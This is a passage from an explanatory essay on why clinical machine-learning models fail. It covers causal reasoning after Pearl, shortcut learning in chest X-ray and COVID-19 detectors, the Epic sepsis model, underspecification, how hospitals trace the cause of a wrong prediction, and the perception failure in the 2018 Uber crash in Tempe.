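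The predicted 5% risk was correct for asthmatics who received intensive care, but the hospital used it as a reason to withhold that care. Retraining would not fix the problem. A model trained on the new records would predict a 30% risk for asthmatics, the hospital would admit them to intensive care again, and the next year's records would again show a 5% risk.

### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts such questions into a hierarchy. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) gives examples for each level, and the table adds a version for pneumonia.

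| Level | Notation | Pearl's example | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | $P(y\mid x)$ | What does a symptom tell me about a disease? | How often do asthmatics with pneumonia die? |
| Intervention | $P(y\mid do(x))$ | If I take aspirin, will my headache be cured? | How many asthmatics would die if we sent them home? |
| Counterfactual | $P(y_x\mid x',y')$ | Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? | Would this patient, who died at home, have lived in intensive care? |

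The expression $P(y\mid x)$ is the probability of $y$ among cases where $x$ happened to be true, while $P(y\mid do(x))$ is the probability of $y$ if someone makes $x$ true. In the invented hospital, the probability of death given asthma is 0.05, but it is 0.30 for an asthmatic whom the hospital sends home. The model estimates the first probability, but the hospital needs the second to decide whether to send an asthmatic home.

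In counterfactual notation, $y_x$ means the outcome $y$ that would have occurred under $x$, given that $x'$ and $y'$ actually occurred. Even a good experiment can leave a question about such an outcome partly open. Suppose a trial showed that 30 of every 100 asthmatics would die at home and 5 would die in intensive care, and a patient goes home and dies. Intensive care would have saved 25 of the 30 who die at home if all 5 who die in intensive care would also have died at home, and all 30 if none of those 5 would have. The chance that it would have saved this patient is therefore between 83% and 100%. The trial's death rates cannot narrow that range, because nobody can treat the same patient both ways. As Pearl notes, civil courts ask whether an injury would, more likely than not, have been avoided but for the defendant's action, so a court could answer yes here without knowing the exact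 probability.

"All the impressive achievements of deep learning amount to just curve fitting," Pearl said in 2018, as quoted in Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect*. He meant that a trained neural network is a function fitted to recorded data, like a line drawn through points on graph paper. Some researchers object that deep learning tries to avoid fitting its training data too closely, whereas ordinary curve fitting seeks the closest fit possible. Pearl replies that the objective doesn't matter as long as the system optimises some property of the observed data without reference to the world outside them.

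Pearl told the magazine that it was impressive how many problems pure curve fitting could solve, although the phrase sounds dismissive. The phrase also applies to methods other than neural networks. Cooper and colleagues had already called neural networks a "curve-fitting procedure" in 1997, but logistic regression, which the project preferred, fits a curve too.

### What observational data cannot settle

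The hierarchy rests on a formal result about observational data, which are records of what happened when nobody intervened for the sake of the study. Unlimited data of this kind would give the exact joint distribution of every recorded variable, but two different causal processes can produce the same distribution and give different values of $P(y\mid do(x))$. So without causal assumptions, no formula or algorithm that takes only the distribution as input can give the correct effect in general. *Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* (2025) presents this as a standard result that goes back to Pearl.

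For example, a second hospital could have records identical to the invented hospital's. It also sends asthmatics to intensive care, where 5% die, but only 3% would die at home, perhaps because nurses visit them every day. Any learning method would produce the same model for both hospitals. Using it to decide to send asthmatics home would cause deaths at the first hospital, though it would be harmless at the second. A larger data set would only make the estimate of the 5% death rate more precise.

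Such ambiguous cases are typical in a particular mathematical sense, according to the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, from Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. The theorem concerns structural causal models, which are sets of equations that specify how each variable arises from others and from unobserved factors. As *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) states it, the models for which observational data settle every question about interventions have measure zero. Roughly, a model picked at random has no more chance of being one of them than a random number between 0 and 1 has of being exactly one half. Real causal processes are not drawn at random, but a developer who believes that a hospital is one of the exceptions needs a reason from outside the data. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (2021) applies the result to neural networks and finds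 that a network can reproduce the observational distribution and still give the wrong effects for interventions.

None of this means that people can never learn about effects from records. It means that they need causal assumptions as well. Take another 1,000 invented patients, half of them treated at home:

| | Deaths at home | Deaths in hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 8 of 400 (2%) | 1 of 100 (1%) |
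| Severe cases | 30 of 100 (30%) | 60 of 400 (15%) |
| All cases | 38 of 500 (7.6%) | 61 of 500 (12.2%) |

Overall, patients died less often at home, although hospital treatment halved the death rate in mild and severe cases alike. Severity is a confounder here, because it influenced both where doctors treated patients and whether the patients died. If severity $z$ is the only confounder, the effect of choosing place $x$ for everyone is

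$$P(y\mid do(x))=\sum_z P(y\mid x,z)\,P(z)$$

Half of the patients are mild cases and half severe, so this gives $0.5\times 2\%+0.5\times 30\%=16\%$ for treatment at home and 8% for treatment in hospital, which reverses the comparison. A neural network could be very useful for estimating the death rates in this formula when there are hundreds of features instead of one, and Pearl says that deep learning excels at this. But the formula depends on the assumption that nothing else influenced both treatment and survival. Pearl shows that the data can neither confirm nor refute this assumption, so someone has to defend it with medical knowledge.

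The usual way to avoid the assumption is to assign treatment at random. In 1997 Cooper and colleagues rejected this for pneumonia as unethical, because some severely ill patients would have been treated at home and fared worse there. They instead proposed randomly choosing which doctors would see the model's prediction before deciding where to treat a patient, then comparing how the two groups' patients fared.

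### Pearl's wider claim about AI

In the same 2018 paper, Pearl made the much broader claim that purely statistical machine learning systems cannot reason about interventions or about what might have been, and therefore cannot be the basis for human-level AI. He added that no learning machine in use at the time could answer questions about interventions it had not encountered before, such as a ban on cigarettes.

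The formal result supports this only for systems that have only observational data and no outside causal assumptions. Large language models have more to draw on, because they train on text that includes reports of experiments, medical advice and arguments about what would have happened if someone had acted differently. A language model trained on textbooks that describe asthma as dangerous for pneumonia patients has information that was missing from the Pittsburgh records. A system that can run its own experiments also has more than observational data.

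Pearl has since changed his mind about part of this. In an Amstat News interview (2023), his co-author Mackenzie asked whether AI programs still only fitted functions to data, and Pearl answered that this had changed. *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind* reproduces more of the interview, including his statement that the restrictions of the hierarchy "do not hold anymore". It also includes a chatbot's answer to a counterfactual question. Two soldiers fire on a captain's signal and a prisoner dies. Would the prisoner have lived if the first soldier had not fired? The chatbot correctly answered no, because the second soldier would still have fired. One correct answer to a familiar type of puzzle is little evidence of how reliable such answers are, but Pearl's 2018 description of learning machines no longer fits current systems.

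According to a February 2026 post quoted in New Savanna's *scaling wont get you to agi* (2026), he still thinks that making language models bigger will not overcome certain mathematical limitations. In the post's example, these models never receive hospitals' raw data on treatments and learn instead from doctors' written interpretations. Learning from doctors would have helped in the pneumonia case, because the doctors knew that asthma was dangerous, but it becomes a weakness when the doctors are wrong or nobody has studied the treatment.

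Advances in other AI systems do not change what a supervised model can learn from hospital records alone. A model trained on inpatient records to predict death estimates the risk of death under the care those inpatients received.

### Was the model unreadable, or was the question wrong?

Caruana tells the asthma story as a warning against using models that nobody understands. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, instead attribute the failure to "Application to the Wrong Question", one of several reasons they give for why clinical models fail. The model estimated how likely a patient was to survive with the usual hospital care, but its users wanted to know how likely the patient was to survive at home without that care.

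The project's own papers support this reading. In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) explained that a model trained only on inpatients had learned to predict death among inpatients, so they named its two classes "low risk" and "high risk" instead of "treat at home" and "admit". Using such predictions to decide whom to admit requires an assumption that Cooper and colleagues stated in 1997, that a patient with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Asthmatics are an obvious counterexample. The features did not quite match the admission decision either, because they recorded the most abnormal findings from the first 48 hours in hospital, and a doctor would not have had all of these when deciding whether to admit someone.

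The study of dire outcomes included patients treated at home, but it needed a similar assumption. Its neural network recommended home treatment for 394 of the 686 test patients, and 5 of them (1.3%) had a dire outcome. Doctors had sent 280 patients home, and 5 of those (1.8%) had a dire outcome. From this the researchers estimated that the network could save the United States about $1.5 billion a year without making care worse. But 132 of the 394 had been treated in hospital, and nobody knows how they would have fared at home. The paper's figures imply that 3 of these 132 patients (2.3%) had a dire outcome despite hospital care, compared with 2 of the 262 (0.8%) whom the doctors sent home and the network would have sent home too. With so few cases the difference may be chance, but it is what one would expect if the doctors had noticed dangers that the network missed. Cooper and colleagues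 call their analysis preliminary and say the assumption almost certainly does not hold exactly.

Caruana's own lecture contains a good argument for Lasko's position. An insurer deciding how much money to set aside should use a model in which asthma lowers the risk, because asthmatics will continue to receive intensive care and the prediction will therefore be accurate. The same model is dangerous for deciding whom to admit. Caruana concludes that "the problem is in the data", but the two uses involve the same data and differ only in the question being asked.

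A fully readable model would have revealed the error without removing it. The rule-based model was readable and still learned the asthma pattern, as did logistic regression. A person had to notice the error, which required already knowing that asthma is dangerous. A reader without that knowledge might have accepted the rule as a discovery. Habaraduwa (2024) similarly argues in *Inductive Models for Artificial Intelligence Systems are Insufficient without Good Explanations* that decision trees and linear regression show which features matter to the prediction, but people have to work out why. Caruana and colleagues also warn against reading their additive models causally.

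Lasko and colleagues particularly object to repairing the model by changing the asthma weight. In the invented hospital, for example, deleting the asthma feature and retraining would make the model predict a 9.5% risk of death for everyone, since 95 of the 1,000 patients died. With a threshold of 8%, nobody goes home, so the asthmatics are safe but the model is useless. With a threshold of 10%, everybody goes home, including the asthmatics, whose risk at home is 30%. With real data, deleting the feature might not even remove the pattern, because other features, such as wheezing, could carry some of the same information. An expert could raise the asthma weight by hand until the prediction reached 30%, but that number would come from the expert, not the records, and the model would still predict everyone else's risk in hospital.

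Readability was still useful, as Lasko and colleagues agree. The team had written down its assumption in general terms, but it took reading one of the model's rules to find a specific group of patients for whom the assumption was false. A black box trained on the same records would have had the same fault, but it would have been harder to notice. However, with data on both kinds of treatment from a suitable experiment, a neural network could have estimated the risk at home even if nobody could read its weights.

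Cooper and colleagues cite a controlled trial with 1,743 pneumonia patients in which giving doctors a mortality model's predictions reduced hospital resource use without harming patients. The doctors could combine each prediction with what they knew about the patient, so the trial supports using such a model as an aid to doctors, but it does not show that a hospital could safely send home every patient with a low predicted risk.

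## Why do models pass their tests and then fail in use?

The pneumonia models estimated inpatient deaths accurately, but using those estimates to decide whom to send home was dangerous. In other cases the predictions themselves are wrong. A model scores well on the patients its developers held back for testing, then does much worse at another hospital.

### Why a held-out test misses a shortcut

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has no stable link to the outcome of interest. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a neural network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn it around the lesions they judged cancerous.

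Suppose a clinic has 1,000 photographs, 200 of melanomas and 800 of harmless lesions, and surgeons had marked 180 of the melanomas and 40 of the harmless lesions with ink. The rule "ink means melanoma" is right for 940 photographs, or 94%. Developers usually pick the test set at random from the same collection, so the rule scores about 94% on the test too. Photographs taken before any surgeon has seen the patient have no ink, so the rule misses every melanoma in them.

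A larger test set would only measure the 94% more precisely, because ink is a good predictor in this collection. The ink may even carry information that the rest of the photograph lacks, since the surgeon could feel the lesion and question the patient. A model that ignored ink would then score lower, and a developer choosing by test score would reject it.

This rule is easy to read, so a model does not have to be opaque to use a shortcut. But anyone who read the rule would see the problem at once, whereas nobody can find a reliance on ink by reading through a network's millions of weights.

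### Six sources of failure

Lasko and colleagues call the general problem a failure to transport between sites. A "site" is a place and a time, so a model can also fail a few years later in the hospital where it was developed. They attribute every such failure to differences between the training data and the data in use, and list six sources of these differences, four of which developers can control.

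Overfitting means relying on patterns that occur in the training data only by chance. It is the only cause of failure that a test on held-out patients from the same source is designed to catch, because chance patterns do not recur in those patients. Information leaks are harder to notice. For example, developers may end sepsis patients' records at the onset of sepsis but keep the whole stay for everyone else. The model can then identify patients without sepsis from events that typically happen shortly before discharge, such as coming off a ventilator. The test set contains the same leak, so the model's score looks excellent.

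The third source of failure is a change in definitions, such as when two hospitals use different codes for the same laboratory test or define sepsis differently. The fourth is applying a model to the wrong question, as with asthma and home treatment.

The last two sources, differences in patients and in local practice, are part of medicine itself. Diet, genes and exposure to drugs differ between populations, so some causes of a disease are more common in some places than in others. This can also make a model look better than it is, because it may do better at a new site that has more easy cases. Doctors also differ in which tests they order and when, and a flexible model can learn to base its predictions on details such as whether a laboratory ran a test at the weekend or which machine took an X-ray.

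Lasko and colleagues do not consider it cheating for a model to learn details that vary between hospitals. Radiologists also want to know who ordered a film and why, and removing all such details might leave a model with little to use. They prefer to separate what varies between sites from what stays the same. In one of their examples, a model that reads retinal scans had an error rate of 5.5% in its internal test and 46% on scans from another type of machine. The researchers split the task between two models, one that maps the layers of tissue and another that uses the map to decide whether to refer the patient. Retraining only the first model on the new machine's scans reduced the error rate to 3%.

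This problem is older than black-box models. Lasko and colleagues recall that in 1961 Homer Warner built the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease, which multiplied simple conditional probabilities. It failed on data from other sites, and a 1966 follow-up study attributed the failure to differences in those probabilities between sites.

### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known demonstration with neural networks. The team collected 158,323 chest X-rays, of which 112,120 came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but in only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. The team trained the same type of network on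 NIH data, on Mount Sinai data and on both, and kept the Indiana data for external validation.

| Training data | AUC on held-out images from the same source | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The combined network also had the best score in Indiana, although Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia and the differences there may be due to chance. Pooling the data inflated the test score without obviously harming the model. A hospital that expected 0.931 would have got something closer to 0.815.

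The combined network's AUC was 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH, about the same as for the networks trained on one source. The extra performance came from comparing patients across hospitals. In the combined test set, about 92% of the patients with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of those without it came from NIH. Consider all pairs of one patient with pneumonia and one without. A rule that ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient gets about 74% of these pairs right and ties on another 25%. Counting each tie as half gives an AUC of 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule. By the same arithmetic, the network must have ranked about 98% of the pairs from different hospitals correctly.

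Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital from an image alone, and it recognised 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left and right. Cropping out the token would not have stopped the network from identifying the hospital, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to do so with at least 95% certainty.

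To check that the difference in prevalence was responsible, the team built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Overall prevalence was 5% in every set, but the prevalence at each hospital varied from set to set.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC, same sources | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
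| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The balanced network had the lowest test score and the highest score in Indiana. Choosing among the five networks by test score would have selected the one that did worst in Indiana. The Indiana scores are imprecise, and their confidence intervals overlap, but the gap between test and Indiana scores was statistically significant for every network except the balanced one.

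The problem can also occur when a model is trained at a single hospital. A network separated 6,254 images from Mount Sinai's emergency department and inpatient wards without an error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

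Opacity hid the cause of this failure, but it was not the cause. The hospital-only rule consists of two numbers that anyone can read, yet it scores 0.861 in the joint test and would score 0.5 in Indiana, where every patient comes from the same place. Zech and colleagues point out that their network has almost seven million parameters, and that the methods for finding which features drive its predictions are inexact. Anyone with outside data could still see the drop in performance without examining the network's internals.

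### COVID-19 and the worst possible data set

In 2020 researchers hurried to build networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, and many reported high accuracy. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) reports that the training data often came from two sources, one with only positive cases and one with only negative cases. Any consistent difference between the sources then predicts the label perfectly.

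One reconstruction of such a data set combined 408 positive X-rays, gathered from figures in scientific papers and from websites, with 112,120 negative ones from NIH. A network trained on it did well on held-out images but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from Valencia in Spain. More surprisingly, a network trained on the Valencia images also did well on held-out images from Valencia and poorly on X-rays from elsewhere, even though the Valencia images came from one region and a single research team had published them.

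To see what the networks were using, DeGrave and colleagues altered the images. When they replaced the left/right marker on a negative X-ray with one from a positive X-ray, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold. Swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. Moving the patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to appear in positive cases, also raised the odds. These tests used few images, but they directly show that the markers and shoulder position affected the output, which a drop in AUC cannot show.

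Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, found an even larger gap. They cropped the images to the lungs to remove markers and text, then trained a network on German COVID-19 cases and NIH pneumonia cases. Its AUC was 1.00 on held-out images from those sources but 0.38, worse than guessing, on images from other sources. They also found that many earlier studies had used pneumonia images of children aged one to five, while the COVID-19 patients were mostly adults, so a network could separate the groups by rib cage size.

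The gap did not shrink when DeGrave and colleagues tried a smaller network and a logistic regression. The logistic regression used 1,024 features extracted by another network, so it did not test a fully readable model, but the result does suggest that the data contributed more to the gap than the size of the network did. The documentation showed how researchers had assembled the data, and a reader could have predicted the problem from it without seeing the model's weights. Because the model was opaque, people could overlook the problem and trust the score.

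External validation can also miss a shortcut. If men and women have different infection rates everywhere, a network that infers sex from the image will keep some of its accuracy at every hospital without detecting any disease. DeGrave and colleagues showed that networks can recognise sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from new hospitals.

Better data help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested four COVID-19 collections for particular shortcuts and found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public collection from computer scientists. It found none of the shortcuts it tested for in the three collections curated by medical professionals. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) cites a review that rated almost all of 232 early COVID-19 prediction models at high or unclear risk of bias.

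### The first Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of US hospitals were already using Epic's first sepsis model when a University of Michigan team published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* in 2021. The study used the model's scores from 38,455 hospitalisations at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them (7%), and the model's AUC was 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6 points, the model flagged 18% of all hospitalisations but missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67%). Only about 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. An alarm is meant to catch patients with sepsis whom doctors have not given antibiotics in time, and the model flagged only 183 of these patients.

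Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. It had used 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, so a shortage of data cannot explain why the University of Michigan team found lower accuracy. The university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* points to how Epic labeled sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use differently, and had dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and left out alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition of sepsis was not the one that mattered to patients.

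Michigan's result was not typical of every hospital. Tuttle and colleagues cite external AUCs for the first model from 0.47 to 0.83, and Wong and colleagues found 0.65 to 0.84 when they ran it in the background at four health systems. The model therefore performed about as well as advertised in some places and no better than chance in others. Even for the second version, the score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a threshold copied from another health system could be badly wrong.

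The first version of Epic's sepsis model was a logistic regression, so complexity was not the problem, but secrecy probably delayed the discovery. Published weights would have shown doctors that the model relied on antibiotics as a predictor, but hospitals also needed a description of the training data to learn how Epic had defined sepsis.

The replacement supports this reading. It is much harder to follow than the first version, yet Wong and colleagues found that it did better on every measure at all four health systems. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* notes that Epic trained the new version on a standard clinical definition of sepsis and that hospitals train it on their own data. Several things changed at once, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the improvement. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August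 2025.

### Same test score, different model

In the examples so far, the training data contained a misleading pattern, and any model that fitted the data well would have tended to use it. D'Amour and colleagues describe another cause of failure, called underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. The two small networks that classified all six invented patients correctly but disagreed about patient P are a simple example.

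Researchers test for underspecification by training the same model repeatedly, changing only the random starting weights, and comparing the results on unfamiliar data. If the data alone were at fault, all the copies should fail in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image-recognition network. The copies' accuracy on ordinary test photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs gave almost no indication of how it would compare with the others on the pixelated ones.

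The same thing happened with ten copies of a network for detecting diabetic eye disease, which differed only in the random start of their final stage of training. Their AUCs varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set, and the smaller sample (287 images against 3,712) could not easily explain all the extra variation. Two copies gave nearly identical risk estimates for the four familiar camera types but clearly different ones for the new one. A similar experiment with skin photographs gave weaker evidence. Accuracy varied between copies for some skin types, but chance could account for most of this, and D'Amour and colleagues call the result exploratory.

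Readable models can be underspecified too. If two blood tests always rise and fall together in the training data, a linear model can put all the weight on either one and score the same. A doctor could read the weights and ask which test is more trustworthy. Nobody can compare the ten eye networks this way, so the only way to tell them apart is to try them on new kinds of images before patients depend on them. Opacity matters more here than in the other cases because it prevents people from reading the weights, which is the only check that needs no new data.

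Simple models are not necessarily safer. *Epistemic Compression* (Lukas, 2026) argues for them using data from 68,546 intensive-care stays between 2008 and 2019. A neural network that predicted deaths fell from an AUC of 0.954 to 0.760 over time, while a logistic regression with features chosen by experts went from 0.733 to 0.739. But the 0.954 is the network's score on its own training data, so the fall reflects both overfitting and real change in the hospital. The network's larger drop would have disappointed its users more, but it still ranked patients slightly better than the logistic regression in the later period.

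### How common are these failures now?

Most of these studies are several years old, and their networks are small by current standards. But recent reviews show that many developers still do not run external validation, the test that would expose a failure. In 2025, *Publicly Available Datasets for Artificial Intelligence in Neurosurgery* found external validation for only 22.6% of models. Reviews from 2026 found it in 9 of 29 studies (*Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus*), 9 of 22 studies on lung nodules (*Comparative diagnostic accuracy of radiomics, deep learning, and hybrid AI*), and 7 of 15 studies (*Deep learning models for pancreatic cancer detection on CT*). None of the pancreatic cancer studies had tested a model prospectively in clinical work. *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* examined 91 studies from 2025 and found that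 external validation was becoming more common, though checks of whether predicted risks match actual ones remained weak.

When researchers do test models on outside data, the average drop in performance is often modest. *Artificial intelligence in endoscopic prediction of submucosal invasion in gastric neoplasms* reports a sensitivity of 0.72 for externally validated systems and 0.79 for those with only internal tests, with similar specificity. In a review of lupus models, the sensitivities were 0.90 and 0.92. These averages compare different studies, not the same models in two places, and individual results vary widely. The lupus review estimates that sensitivity in a new external study could fall anywhere between 0.32 and 0.99.

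When the same model is tested in two places, the change in its performance varies widely. All six models in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* did somewhat worse on outside data. In *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers*, one brain-scan model's accuracy rose from 96.4% to 98.2% at a new hospital, while a speech model's AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.78. A handwriting and movement model's balanced accuracy fell from about 82% to between 38% and 65% on languages absent from its training data. None of these reviews measures how many of the losses come from shortcuts, and a different mix of patients or a different definition can produce the same drop.

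*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) concludes that foundation models do not solve shortcut learning. These models learn from very large collections of images before developers adapt them to particular tasks, and they need fewer labelled examples and usually perform better. The paper traces shortcuts to large differences between groups in how common a disease is, as in the experiment with the five sets of X-rays, and proposes adjusting the predictions as if the disease were equally common in every group.

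Some image-based tests of larger models barely require the images. *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts* (2026) cites a finding that models reach most of their full accuracy on medical multiple-choice benchmarks with images when given only the text. A high score on such a benchmark is therefore little evidence that a model can read a scan.

A network that could identify the hospital does not necessarily use it to predict disease, as *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out. To establish that it does, researchers must change the suspected feature, leave the clinical content alone and see whether the prediction changes, much as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers. *RoentMod* (2025) does this with artificially modified chest X-rays and finds signs that leading diagnostic models use shortcuts. Adding the modified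 images to the training data reduced the use of these shortcuts and improved detection of every condition studied, including on two outside data sets.

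## How do people find the cause of a wrong prediction?

External validation can show that a model makes too many errors, but a hospital that has to account for one death must work backwards from that case to find out why the model gave that output and why the patient died. The hospital can often explain the output by rerunning the model, but it needs evidence about the patient to explain the death.

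### Working back from patient P

Patient P is the invented patient whose blood test results, 3.4 and 2, fall in the gap between those of three past patients who survived and three who died. Suppose the hospital used the linear SVM, which scored P at −0.04 and so predicted survival, but P died.

The hospital starts by saving the inputs as the model received them, along with the model's version and the threshold used that day. Delay is risky because staff correct records and suppliers update models. If the laboratory had since halved the second test's values and the hospital had retrained the model, P's score would now be +0.14. An investigator using the new model would see a correct prediction of death and might conclude that nothing had gone wrong.

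Next, someone runs the saved model on the saved inputs. If the score is not −0.04, the fault may lie between the laboratory and the model, for instance in a program that converts units or fills in missing values. If the score is the same, staff compare the inputs with the original laboratory slip. Suppose the slip shows 4.3 and a clerk typed 3.4. With the right number, the linear SVM scores +0.32, the three nearest neighbours are D, E and B, and the Gaussian SVM scores just above zero. All three methods then predict death, so the typing error would explain their wrong predictions. The first of the two small networks still scores −1, so it would have been wrong even without the typing error.

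The label needs checking too. If "died" in the training data means "died in hospital" and P died at home ten days after discharge, the model was right about what it was trained to predict. The hospital's complaint would then be about the choice of label.

Changing one input at a time shows what the output depended on. Starting from P, the first network's prediction reverses when the second result, $y$, rises above 2.6. The score formula that holds near P, $2y-5$, would put the reversal at 2.5, but one hidden unit switches off at 2.4 and the score becomes $y-2.6$. It is therefore safer to run the model at each new value than to rely on the local formula.

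One death may not mean the model malfunctioned. Suppose 200 later patients scored between −0.1 and 0, and 60 of them died. Then three in ten predictions of survival in that range are wrong, and P's death is an ordinary example. The hospital can still check what the 60 had in common. Suppose 45 of the 80 patients over 70 died, but only 15 of the 120 younger patients did. The model has no information about age, so age is an obvious possible cause of the errors.

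At least two causes could explain these figures. Older patients may be more likely to die than younger patients with the same blood results, or doctors may have discharged older patients too early because the model predicted that they would survive. Adding age to the model would improve its predictions in both cases, but changing the discharge policy would save lives only in the second. To tell the two apart, the hospital could run the model on new patients without showing doctors the scores. If older patients with scores like P's still die as often, early discharge prompted by the score is not the explanation.

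A suspected cause needs to be tested on new patients, because someone who compares error rates across enough groups of the original patients will find one that stands out by chance. Deliberately varying the suspected cause also helps, as Zech and colleagues did with the share of pneumonia cases from each hospital.

### Which past patients produced the prediction?

An investigator can also ask how much the output depended on each training record. The direct method is to delete one record, retrain the model and score P again.

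| Record deleted | Nearest neighbours ($k=3$) | Linear SVM |
|---|---|---|
| None | survive, 2 to 1 | −0.04 |
| A, E or F | survive, 2 to 1 | −0.04 |
| B | die, 2 to 1 | +0.11 |
| C | die, 2 to 1 | −0.11 |
| D | survive, 2 to 1 | −0.20 |

B's record is worth checking, because if B died and a clerk recorded the wrong outcome, the hospital would have found a real fault. Without C's record, the nearest-neighbour method predicts death, but the linear SVM predicts survival more firmly, even though C survived. This happens because the SVM's boundary tilts and leaves P further on the survivors' side. A training case's influence therefore depends on the method as well as the case, and a resemblance between two patients does not show whether one raised or lowered the other's score.

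Retraining with one record deleted reveals little about the two small networks. Both have zero training error on all six patients, so they also have zero error on any five, and deleting a record gives no reason to prefer one network over the other. With large networks, the method also takes a lot of computation, since a training set of 100,000 images would require 100,000 retrainings. Influence functions use the trained weights to estimate the effect of removing a record without retraining, but they can be unreliable for deep networks. Even exact retraining is hard to interpret if a new random start changes the prediction as much as the deletion does.

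The hospital may want to add P to the training data as a death, which would correct the output for P. The linear SVM's formula would become roughly $0.95x+0.68y-3.57$, and P would score +1. But the score of a patient with results of 3 and 2 would rise from −0.20 to +0.62, so the model would now predict death for some patients based on P alone. Whether this change improves the model depends on why P died.

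Suppose P died of an allergic reaction to an antibiotic, and the hospital's data have no column for allergies. Each of these models would give P the same score as a patient with the same results, 3.4 and 2, but no allergy. Reading the weights, listing the neighbours and deleting records can explain the score, but they cannot reveal the allergy, because it was never in the data. The second network correctly predicted P's death using only the first blood test. If the allergy killed P, that network was right by luck, and the hospital would be wrong to replace the SVM with it because of this case.

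### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with an experimental driving system by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, and an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents without assigning legal blame, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. This is the sequence in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

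| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still, not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, switching several times | Standing still or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, not in the car's path |
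| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's path; system plans to steer around |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; system holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds; system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | – | Operator takes the wheel at 39 mph |

The sensors detected the woman in time, but the system failed to predict where she was going. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical report from the same investigation, explains why. The system predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a goal that depended on its class. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane normally had the goal of continuing along that lane. An object classed as "other" had no goal, so the system treated it as standing still. Whenever the classification changed, the system stopped using the object's past positions.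 A few seconds of those positions would have shown the woman moving steadily towards the car's lane, but the system kept starting again from a single position, which was not enough to show her direction.

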